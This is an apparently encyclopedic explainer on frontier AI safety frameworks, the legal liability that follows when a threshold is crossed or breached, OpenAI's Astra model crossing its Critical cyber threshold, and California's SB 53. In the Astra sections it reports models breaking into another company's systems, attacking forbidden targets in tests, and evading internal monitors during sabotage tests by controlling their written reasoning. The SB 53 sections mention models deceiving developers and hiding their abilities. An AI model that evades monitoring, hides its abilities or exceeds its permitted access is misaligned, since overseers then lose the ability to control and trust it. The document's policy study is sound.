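# Corporate accountability and liability when a frontier AI developer exceeds a safety threshold

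## What a safety threshold is and what it means to exceed one

In artificial intelligence, a safety threshold is a level of danger that a developer describes in advance. The developer promises to add certain protections, withhold the model from the public, or stop developing it if one of its models reaches that level. Most companies that make such promises are frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Each publishes its thresholds in a safety framework, though the companies use names like "Responsible Scaling Policy" or "Preparedness Framework".

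Anthropic published the first frontier AI safety framework in September 2023. Sixteen companies agreed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to write their own, and four more joined later. Twelve companies had published a framework by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

Safety thresholds began as voluntary self-regulation, but some of the commitments attached to them are now legally binding. California, for example, requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish. A question that used to concern a company's reputation is therefore now a legal one: who is accountable, to whom, and with what consequences, when a model reaches a safety threshold or reaches it without the promised protections.

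### The parts of a safety framework

Most frameworks have four parts: a category of danger, a capability threshold in that category, the safeguards tied to that threshold, and a person or body with the power to decide. The most common categories are biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research itself. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review that more than 30 countries and international organisations helped to guide, calls the underlying logic an "if-then commitment", meaning that the developer will take certain measures if a model turns out to have a certain ability.

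Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on July 8, sets a threshold for chemical and biological weapons, for example. A model reaches it if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a weapon with catastrophic potential and use it. The safeguards include classifiers (separate programs that screen for and block dangerous content), exemptions from the classifiers for trusted users only, constant attempts by testers to get round the defences, and security controls against theft of the model.

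The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the company's risk assessment is adequate and what that means for the model. They then inform the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body outside the board. But if the case for going ahead rests heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose similar risks anyway, the board and the trust must both approve.

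Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets thresholds called "Critical Capability Levels", each describing the minimum capabilities a model would need to cause severe harm along some foreseeable path. It also sets an alert threshold below each level, which should show that a model is getting close before it reaches the level itself. An alert leads to a response plan, which usually consists of safeguards. But if the company judges that the model is still far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable, the plan may be to move the alert threshold.

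Not every framework firmly requires the developer to stop. METR found that nine of the twelve frameworks include capability thresholds, nine include conditions for halting a release, and eight include conditions for halting development.

### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

A capability threshold describes what a model can do, while a risk threshold limits the probability and size of the harm that someone is prepared to accept, whatever the model can do. Older industries routinely use risk thresholds. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives two examples. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent a plane from flying on and landing safely should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. For British nuclear plants, a risk of death to a member of the public above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and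 one below one in a million is broadly acceptable.

A little arithmetic connects the two. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, calculate the expected yearly harm from one type of attack as

expected harm = N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts per year, P the probability that an attempt succeeds, and h the harm per success. The model's own contribution is the harm with AI minus the harm without it. Take some invented numbers. Without AI, criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, 2% succeed, and each success costs $5 million, which comes to $100 million. With the model's help they make 1,500 attempts and 4% succeed, which comes to $300 million. The model adds $200 million. Now suppose the developer restricts the model to vetted customers, and this cuts the added harm to a tenth. The capability has not changed at all, but the added risk is down to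 $20 million.

People care about risk in the end, but the frameworks mostly use capabilities because nobody can estimate the risk well. Anterola and colleagues say that most of the inputs in their model are their own illustrative assumptions. Even the figure with the best outside support, the worldwide damage from cybercrime, is about $500 billion a year with a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Koessler and colleagues also worry that a company that has to stay under a risk limit has a reason to produce low estimates. They recommend that developers define risk thresholds, use them to set capability thresholds, and base decisions mainly on the capability thresholds.

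This choice affects whether a model exceeds a threshold. Google DeepMind's cyber threshold of September 2025 depends on "additional expected harm at severe scale", while OpenAI's thresholds describe abilities. Anterola and colleagues point out that the same model can therefore meet the lower of OpenAI's two cyber thresholds without meeting Google DeepMind's. They also say that Anthropic no longer has a cyber threshold.

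### Crossing, breach and harm

When people say a company "exceeded a threshold", they may mean any of three events. A crossing occurs when a model reaches a capability threshold. A breach is a crossing without the safeguards, pause or report that the framework or the law requires. Harm is injury to people or damage to property.

Suppose a company, Larkfield, trains a model, Wren. Under Larkfield's framework, a model exceeds the cyber threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended software without human help. For such a model, Larkfield promises to admit only vetted customers, monitor what they do, guard the model against theft, and report to its board. The chief executive decides whether to release the model.

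In March, Wren breaks into a hardened test network on its own. The safeguards are ready, the chief executive limits access as promised, and the board gets its report. This is a crossing, but it need not be anyone's fault, and one could even say that the framework has worked. The legal question is whether the crossing alone obliges Larkfield to tell anyone outside the company. Such a duty is likely to come only from a specific statute or contract. General liability law does not yet provide a basis for a claim.

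In May a competitor releases a strong model, and Larkfield responds by opening Wren to anyone with a credit card, although the monitoring does not work yet. Nobody gets hurt, but the release breaches the promise Larkfield made to the public in its framework. Without a statute, that promise is difficult to enforce, because an ordinary member of the public has no contract with Larkfield and has lost nothing. If a statute makes the framework binding, a regulator can act on the breach alone.

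In July a criminal gang uses Wren to shut down a hospital network, and patients die. The questions are now about causation and compensation, including whether the gang would have succeeded without Wren and whether working monitoring would have caught them in time.

Harm can occur without a breach. Suppose Larkfield had never opened Wren to the public, and the gang had instead stolen a vetted customer's account and evaded monitoring that worked as designed. Larkfield would have kept every promise, and the patients would still have died. Whether their families could recover anything would depend on whether the law requires fault. Compliance would not be enough to clear Larkfield of fault, because Larkfield wrote the framework itself and a court might think that a careful company would have promised more. In the earlier version, the breach would help the families show carelessness, but they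 would still have to link the missing monitoring to the deaths.

Real crossings are much less clear than Wren's. After two and a half years under its policy, Anthropic (2026) conceded that preset capability levels had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low, but those results don't establish that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were also ambiguous, and such studies take so long that stronger models are available before they finish. When Anthropic could not tell whether a model had passed a threshold, it applied the safeguards as a precaution. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers did the same in 2025.

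This seems sensible as safety practice, but it makes a breach hard for a regulator to prove. There is no breach unless the threshold was crossed, and the company that would have to admit crossing it may not know whether it did.

### Legal routes, and who bears the consequences

Five legal routes come up again and again in this field. They differ in who acts and in what that person must prove.

- Civil penalty: a public authority, such as a state's attorney general, demands money for the state and must prove that the company broke a rule, whether or not anyone was harmed.
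- Negligence: an injured person sues and must prove that the company owed them a duty of reasonable care, fell short of it, and so caused their loss.
- Strict liability: an injured person sues and must prove that the harm came from an activity or a defective product for which the law holds the defendant responsible, however careful the defendant was.
- Derivative suit: shareholders sue on the company's behalf, usually against its directors, and in a claim under Delaware's duty of oversight they must prove bad faith, meaning that the directors made no real attempt to monitor the company's central risks or knowingly ignored the warnings.
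- Criminal prosecution: a public prosecutor must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the defendant committed a defined offence, usually with a guilty state of mind such as knowledge or recklessness.

In March, there is little basis for any of these actions. The breach in May could bring a civil penalty where a statute provides one, and perhaps a prosecution if someone at Larkfield lied to the authorities about the monitoring. Negligence and strict liability claims aren't possible until July. In practice, neither is a derivative suit, because shareholders who sue for the company need a loss to the company, such as a large settlement with the hospitals. Any money they win goes to Larkfield, not to the patients' families.

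The company is usually the one sued or prosecuted, because it answers for what its employees do in the course of their work. If Larkfield has a parent company, or a foundation that controls it, that body is a separate legal person and is not normally liable just because it has control. A claimant would have to show that the parent itself did something wrong, or persuade a court to disregard the separation between the two, which courts seldom do. Victims harmed by a small subsidiary's dangerous model may therefore be unable to recover money from its rich parent.

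Directors, who supervise from the board, owe their duties mainly to the company, so shareholders have to sue them in the company's name. Officers, the executives who run the business, also owe it duties, but they are more likely to have personally caused the harm, and a person who commits a wrong at work can be liable for it alongside the employer. This gives some legal weight to the frameworks' rules on who signs off. Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the decision, and the board normally learns of it afterwards. After a harmful release, a claimant would probably look first at the two people who approved it.

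### How precise the frameworks are

A regulator or court can find a breach only if it is clear enough what the developer promised. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, a set of recommendations from 2025, reasonably suggests that risk thresholds should lead several evaluators with the same resources to the same verdict on the same model, though few frameworks seem likely to pass this test.

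The most detailed evidence comes from Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, an assessment by SaferAI. They scored all twelve published frameworks on 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Each criterion received a score from 0%, for no mention, to 100%. One researcher scored most of the criteria, another scored those on governance, and two more checked the results for consistency. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%, and Cohere scored lowest at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%.

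| Area | Median score | Score with every best existing practice |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks (safeguards and monitoring) | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

For liability, the wording of the companies' policies matters more than their low total scores. No company stated the risk it would accept as a combination of probability and severity. OpenAI, for instance, counted harm as severe if it killed or gravely injured thousands of people or caused hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, but did not state what probability of such harm it would tolerate. No company set a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to bypass them. Most pause commitments contained phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate", and none of the twelve companies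 scored above 50% on having a clear policy to halt. Several companies also measured their own risk against their competitors', so the same release might break a commitment one year but not the next, depending on what others had released. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, a paper from January 2026, notes that cyber thresholds often do not specify whether the imagined attacker is a novice or an expert.

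The frameworks were clearer about who decides whether to proceed with a model, and ten of the twelve scored 50% or more for their procedures for making that decision. But most lacked anyone independent who could object. Only OpenAI and Naver, a South Korean company, scored above 25% for oversight by a board risk committee. At OpenAI, the committee can review the executives' decisions, and the board can reverse them.

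These scores need careful interpretation because Stelling and colleagues read documents and did not inspect practice. A careful company that publishes little therefore scores badly. The benchmark is deliberately demanding. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. They scored Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which the company has since replaced.

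Bengio and colleagues similarly write that frameworks typically lack the explicit numerical risk thresholds used in aviation or nuclear power, and that as of February 2026 there had been few outside assessments of whether developers comply. They attribute this partly to the newness of the frameworks, and partly to the scarcity of public information and the absence of standardised audits. Some companies have started to address this themselves. Anthropic promises a roughly annual third-party review, but the review will focus on whether the company followed its procedures, "not substantive outcomes".

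A developer can also rewrite its framework. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's original policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before the next level. The February 2026 rewrite separated what Anthropic will do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic said that the tests were ambiguous, governments had moved slowly, and one company could not meet the highest requirements alone. It still commits to delaying a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one.

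Other changes came with less explanation. xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds. According to Stelling and colleagues, xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber tests, and the final framework, published that August, omitted them. By July 2026, the expert reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) judged that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause at danger thresholds, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

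## OpenAI's Astra model crosses the company's highest cybersecurity threshold

Astra is the first model OpenAI has placed at the highest level of its safety framework. In August 2026 the company found that Astra might be able to break into well-defended computer systems on its own. It confirmed this on September 1 and released the model two days later. OpenAI's rule for this event was firmer than most developers' rules and required the company to stop development until it had worked out what safeguards such a model needs.

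The rule comes from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. Each category has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release. A model that reaches Critical also needs them during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it, because an insider, a thief or the model itself could do damage without a release.

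In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

- Using tools but no human help, it can find previously unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems and write working exploits for them, at every level of severity. (An exploit is code that uses a flaw to gain access or control, and a hardened system is one with extra defences.)
- Given only a broad goal, it can devise a new strategy for attacking hardened targets and carry it out from start to finish.

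### Four weeks from first finding to release

On August 7 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a conclusion it had reached the night before. Its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol had reached only High. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) lists new controls for work on Astra, including isolated test environments, restricted network access, stronger protection against theft, and monitoring whenever the model acts as an agent. OpenAI paused the internal activities with Astra that did not yet meet these requirements.

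OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave a fuller account on August 18. By then the company was responding to both the possible crossing and a July incident in which other OpenAI models broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. It had paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model improves by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold, and many Astra workloads were paused until staff could move them to more secure environments. Some Astra training and testing continued because it already met the new standard.

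OpenAI estimated that the new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it covered. If staff could not confirm within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert was false, they were expected to pause the work.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on September 1, confirmed that the model was Critical and stated that the safeguards were good enough for release. The company had restarted the large training run on August 28, though some smaller experimental runs remained on hold. It released the model as GPT-6 Astra on September 3. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), a limited set of organisations got access first, and paying ChatGPT users and outside software developers were to follow within days. OpenAI limited the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers, and vetted defenders were to get access later.

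### The evidence for the crossing

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanied the release, reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public benchmark in which a model must turn known flaws in a browser component into working attacks. OpenAI thought this score might be inflated, because Astra could have learned about the flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw but succeeded with a different one it recalled. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 serious flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra did much better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two previously unknown flaws.

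The strongest evidence came from long tests on widely used software. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, the source code and standard tools, and supervised it without offering any ideas. After 29 hours, it had taken over a browser and escaped the barrier meant to contain such an attack. The experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the public version's defences, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt its attack to that version. It also went from an ordinary user's account to full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

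Irregular, an outside security company, got more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges in finding and exploiting flaws in real products, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

Astra arguably did not cross the threshold. The first condition requires success against "many" hardened critical systems, but OpenAI describes only two successes in its own expert tests, and Irregular found none against the targets it considered fully hardened. OpenAI made a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence, as its framework allows, and chose the stricter label given the doubt. It gave up time and computing power by doing so, which makes its decision more believable than a finding of no crossing would have been on the same evidence.

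### What had to stop, and what did

For a Critical cyber model, the framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. The 2025 text gives pages of examples for High models but none for Critical ones. OpenAI wrote at the time that it had no Critical models and expected to update the framework before it reached that level. On August 18, eleven days after announcing that Astra might be Critical, OpenAI was still planning the update.

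On a plain reading, the rule required OpenAI to stop all development of Astra once the model crossed the threshold. OpenAI instead stopped only the work that lacked the new controls.

OpenAI could argue that its framework never required it to halt development. In August, the company had only failed to rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, and for a model that seems likely to cross, the framework requires extra safeguards during development, not a halt. By the time OpenAI confirmed the crossing, it considered the safeguards ready. But if this reading is right, a developer can avoid ever having to halt by investigating until its safeguards are ready, then announcing the crossing and the safeguards together.

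A better defence relies on the word "specified", since the halt lasts only until OpenAI has specified an adequate standard. The security requirements it announced on August 7 were arguably the beginning of one, so work that met them could continue. This reading fits what OpenAI did, but it makes the rule much weaker than it looks, because OpenAI itself writes the standard for resuming work and nothing in the framework requires an outsider to agree to it.

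It is also unclear how much of the pause was due to the framework. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the slowdown in Astra's development as required by the framework. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, likewise read the framework as a commitment to pause at Critical, and reported that OpenAI had never before paused parts of its development over safety. But OpenAI wrote on September 1 that it had paused training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident to make its training systems more secure, so it might have paused without any threshold. The restrictions on Astra from August 7 are better evidence that the framework made a difference, because OpenAI tied them directly to its finding about the model.

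### Who judged the safeguards sufficient

OpenAI itself made the decision, through a process that starts with its Safety Advisory Group, a committee of senior staff. The group receives one report on what a model can do and another on its safeguards. The second must explain how severe harm could occur, which safeguards address each route, how well they work, and how much risk remains. The group then recommends release, asks for more tests, or proposes stronger safeguards.

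The group cannot block anything. The final decision belongs to "OpenAI Leadership", which the framework defines as the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. Leadership appoints the group's chair and its members, who serve for one year. Leadership can also accept any remaining risk and decide without the group.

The board of directors' Safety and Security Committee sits above leadership and can demand reports and review decisions. Whatever powers the committee has in law, the framework does not require its approval for release, so leadership's decision stands unless the board reverses it.

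OpenAI writes in Astra's system card that the internal safeguards report informed the advisory group's recommendation and leadership's conclusion that the safeguards were sufficient for a public launch. Under the framework, Sam Altman, the chief executive, or someone he chose is responsible for that judgment. The chief executive is also responsible for the company's commercial success, and Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* reported that both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing for expected stock market listings. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that the length and strength of safety efforts would depend on market pressures and on how hard it is to verify a model's alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) from inside the company.

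### What outsiders could check

OpenAI published many test results, including some unfavorable to the model. It reported that Astra refused 91.5% of harmful cyber requests in a set of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals), compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Access restrictions also made a large difference. With the ordinary safeguards, Astra completed 2.4% of a set of tasks that involved writing demonstration exploits, compared with 92% under the settings for vetted defenders. Four private companies tried to defeat the safeguards and found no jailbreak that met the criteria for a serious one.

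An outsider cannot tell from the framework whether these results, such as Astra's refusal of 91.5% of the requests, are good enough. Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but OpenAI decides how effective each one has to be. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 text, complained that it was very unclear what level of assurance would suffice.

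Outsiders had to take other matters on trust. OpenAI published only a summary of its safeguards report because the full version contains details that could help attackers. It also withheld the names of the browser and the operating system, whose flaws might still be unpatched. Both decisions seem reasonable, but they limit what anyone else can verify. The public also could not see which Astra workloads continued in August or confirm that they met the new standard. The framework provides for outside testing only where OpenAI thinks a release warrants it and suitable testers are available.

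OpenAI disclosed that Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers told it to carry out certain acts of sabotage, which bears directly on whether the safeguards were sufficient. The monitors work partly by reading the reasoning a model writes before it acts. Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what it wrote there, and less likely to include anything incriminating. OpenAI responded that the test conditions were artificial and that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to break safety restrictions. When OpenAI ran tests modelled on the Hugging Face incident without its normal cyber safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went after forbidden targets 56% of the time and Astra never did. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a caution to the card that a lack of failures in such tests does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

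On November 16, more than two months after Astra went on the market, OpenAI announced closer outside scrutiny in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Four organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, would work inside the company to evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring.

### If OpenAI had released Astra without the safeguards

If OpenAI had released Astra in early August with no new protections, any employee could have reported a violation under the framework. OpenAI promises to investigate such reports and, if they prove correct, to take "appropriate and proportional corrective action". The board could have ordered the company to withdraw the model. But the framework contains no fine or automatic suspension, and it gives nobody outside the company the power to intervene.

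Weakening its safeguards might not even have counted as a violation, because OpenAI may lower them if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must rigorously confirm the release, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and stay more protective than the other developer. These conditions are real limits, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them.

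Only a statute such as California's could therefore have imposed a penalty. One complaint alleges that the actual release violated California's law despite its safeguards.

### Why Anthropic saw no need to pause

On August 14, four days before OpenAI's statement on pacing, Anthropic published a 186-page risk report. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) says the company used the report to reveal a model more capable than its Claude Mythos 5. Axios reported that Anthropic, taking a different position from OpenAI, maintained that it did not have to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in the report. It argued that these safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might call for a pause like OpenAI's.

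That argument depends on Anthropic following its safeguards, and the same report gives a reason to doubt that it does. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers that it had not noticed earlier. Anthropic also raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

Anthropic's policy did not require a pause in such cases either. The version in force that August required Anthropic to keep its practice in line with the safeguards it had described, or to track important departures and report them, generally in a later risk report. Anthropic was also expected to try hard to prevent lasting changes from adding significantly to the risk. Because the policy no longer had a cyber threshold, a model as skilled at hacking as Astra would not have crossed any threshold for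 that skill alone.

Anthropic dropped its earlier commitment to pause when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, Firstpost reported. It argued mainly that if careful developers stop while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful ones lose the chance to do safety research on the strongest models. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. Even if a unilateral pause would achieve little, people who took a job or gave their support because of the promise have a fair complaint.

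The two companies acted more alike than their statements suggest. Executives at both decided that their own safeguards were good enough to proceed, OpenAI's after a pause and Anthropic's without one. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, welcomed the pause but argued that developers should be judged on whether they allow enough time to meet a reasonable safety standard, not on whether they delay for a fixed period. By that measure, Astra may not have been ready even after the pause, and Anthropic may have been careful without one.

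### Who can rewrite the rules

OpenAI's advisory group makes a recommendation on changes to the framework and leadership decides, as with a release. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on August 18 that the company was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds.

OpenAI had good reasons to revise its rules. The text had no standard for Critical models, and the Hugging Face incident had shown that a model could cause harm during testing, long before any release. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out an approach that runs from research through internal use to public release. But a developer that revises its rules after a crossing knows which models it has and how burdensome each possible rule would be. It may well write a stricter rule, as OpenAI did in August for the security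 of its training systems, but it could just as easily write one that its next model already satisfies.

Anthropic has a somewhat stronger check on policy changes. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board must approve them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The company must also publish each new version, with a record of what changed, by the day it takes effect. Anthropic still issued five versions between February 24 and July 8, 2026.

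Some of these changes tightened oversight. According to Anthropic, the April 29 version let the trust request outside reviews of risk reports and approve the reviewers. The April 2 version clarified that the company could pause whenever it saw fit, even where the policy did not require it. The May 26 version revised the threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons to better match the danger Anthropic had in mind.

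A developer can amend its own safety rule after failing to meet it. In 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of safety tests three days after its own three-month deadline, and the new version of its policy extended the interval to six months. Anthropic explained that this would avoid rushed tests of lower quality, which is plausible, and the delay was trivial. Still, a company that missed a deadline set by law could not have doubled it for next time. Anyone who wants to hold a developer to its framework therefore also has to establish which version was in force at the time. This matters a great deal for Astra's release because the 2025 text contains a duty to halt that OpenAI is free to remove.

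## State laws that bind developers to their own frameworks

California was the first American state to make developers' safety frameworks legally binding. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in September 2025, a year after he vetoed a tougher bill, SB 1047. SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that start in 2027. Under SB 53, each large developer writes its own rules and the state can penalise it for breaking them, but the state does not decide how safe a model has to be.

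### Who has to do what

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to any "frontier developer", meaning a company that has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total. The bill places its heaviest duties on "large" frontier developers, defined as those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

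A start-up with billions of dollars from investors but few customers could train a model as capable as Astra without writing a framework. It would still have to publish some basic facts about the model and report serious incidents, but it would face no civil penalty for failing to do so, because the act penalizes only large developers.

A large developer must write, publish and comply with a framework that describes how it approaches ten subjects, including its capability thresholds, its safeguards, its use of outside testers, and the risks of using its own models internally. The company can change the framework at any time, but it must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. This leaves a gap, because a developer could change a rule, release a model the next day, and publish the new rule four weeks later.

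When a large developer releases a new model, it must also publish summaries of the catastrophic risk assessments it made under its framework, their results, and how much outsiders were involved. It can include these summaries in a system card. For models used internally, the developer must send its summaries to California's Office of Emergency Services, which keeps them confidential. The summaries are due every three months unless the developer chooses another reasonable schedule.

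SB 53 also bans all frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how they manage it. For large developers, the ban also covers statements about whether they follow their frameworks. Statements are exempt if they were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances.

Breaking any of these rules carries a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, so a watchdog group or a competitor cannot take a violation to court. Separately, employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents can sue if the company punishes them for reporting a danger or a violation.

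### Crossing, breach and harm under SB 53

Larkfield, the invented company from the first section, is a useful example if we assume it is a large developer. Its model Wren crossed a cyber threshold in March, went on general sale in May without working monitoring, and helped a gang shut down a hospital network in July.

In March, SB 53 would not require Larkfield to immediately tell anyone that it had crossed the threshold. The emergency office might read about it in the next quarterly summary, and the public would learn of it when the model came out. In May, the attorney general could seek a penalty because Larkfield broke its own framework.

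July is less straightforward. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Four kinds of event qualify:

- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and this leads to death or injury.
- The developer loses control of the model, and this causes death or injury.
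- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
- The model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

Only the last of these can occur without harm. The third depends on the act's definition of catastrophic risk, which requires a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evaded its developer's or user's control, or carried out a cyberattack or serious crime with no meaningful human oversight.

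The hospital attack might not meet this definition. The gang was directing Wren, so there was human oversight of a kind, and the number of victims could well be 50 or fewer. SB 53 might therefore not require Larkfield to report the deaths. Even if it did, the public would not see the report, because incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. From 2027 the emergency office will publish only anonymised yearly summaries.

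SB 53 would give the patients' families nothing, but it leaves existing rights and remedies in place, so they could still sue under ordinary liability law. The act sets no capability threshold of its own and requires a pause only if the developer's framework does. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that the final version dropped safety and liability provisions after lobbying by the technology industry.

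### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public test of SB 53 came within weeks. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit that tracks AI companies' safety promises, accused OpenAI of breaking the law with a new coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), this was the first model that OpenAI rated High for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project said the rating required special safeguards in case the model deceived its developer, sabotaged safety research or hid its abilities, and that OpenAI had apparently released the model without them.

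OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, though it conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". It said a model needed the extra safeguards only if it had High cyber ability "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for long periods. The company had concluded from indirect tests and expert judgment that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy, but it admitted that it had no definitive way to measure it.

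The Midas Project pointed out that OpenAI's previous, weaker model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and found them unambiguous. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article for the Midas Project, Gallagher adds that OpenAI acknowledged on page 29 of its safety report that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

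If a court agreed with the Midas Project about the wording, OpenAI's sincere belief in its own reading would not excuse it. The good-faith exception in SB 53 covers misleading statements, not failures to follow the framework, although good faith might reduce the penalty. If the court accepted OpenAI's reading, the attorney general would probably struggle to win, because the state would have to prove that the model had an ability that OpenAI itself cannot reliably measure.

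OpenAI's timing is harder to defend than its reading of the rule. It explained that reading only in the safety report released with the model, even though it had written the rule and knew which model it was about to release. SB 53 also allowed it to amend the framework if it published a reason.

The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could not confirm or deny any investigation. No penalty seems to have followed.

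### The complaint about missing risk tiers

In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate document for regulators, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. OpenAI designates it as its framework under SB 53 and also uses it to meet the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The document covers four categories of risk: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation, and loss of control (when people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model). It describes three tiers of increasing capability for every category except manipulation.

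The Midas Project's second complaint was that OpenAI had not used these tiers. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported in September that the company had assigned no tiers in three releases since May: a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 in July, and GPT-6 Astra in September. OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied with SB 53. It said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach, and the newer document explained how its practices matched specific regulatory requirements.

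The complaint is weak on cyberattacks. Tier 3 repeats the Preparedness Framework's two conditions for a Critical model almost word for word, so anyone who read that Astra was Critical could work out its tier.

Loss of control is a more serious matter, because the Preparedness Framework has no such category. In the newer document, OpenAI writes that it currently estimates how likely and how severe loss-of-control harm would be, and that it reviews the tiers in each category before accepting the remaining risk. SB 53 requires OpenAI to publish a summary of its assessments under its framework. OpenAI seems to have broken that duty if it assessed loss-of-control risk and left the assessment out of the summary, and if it made no assessment, it did not do what its framework describes.

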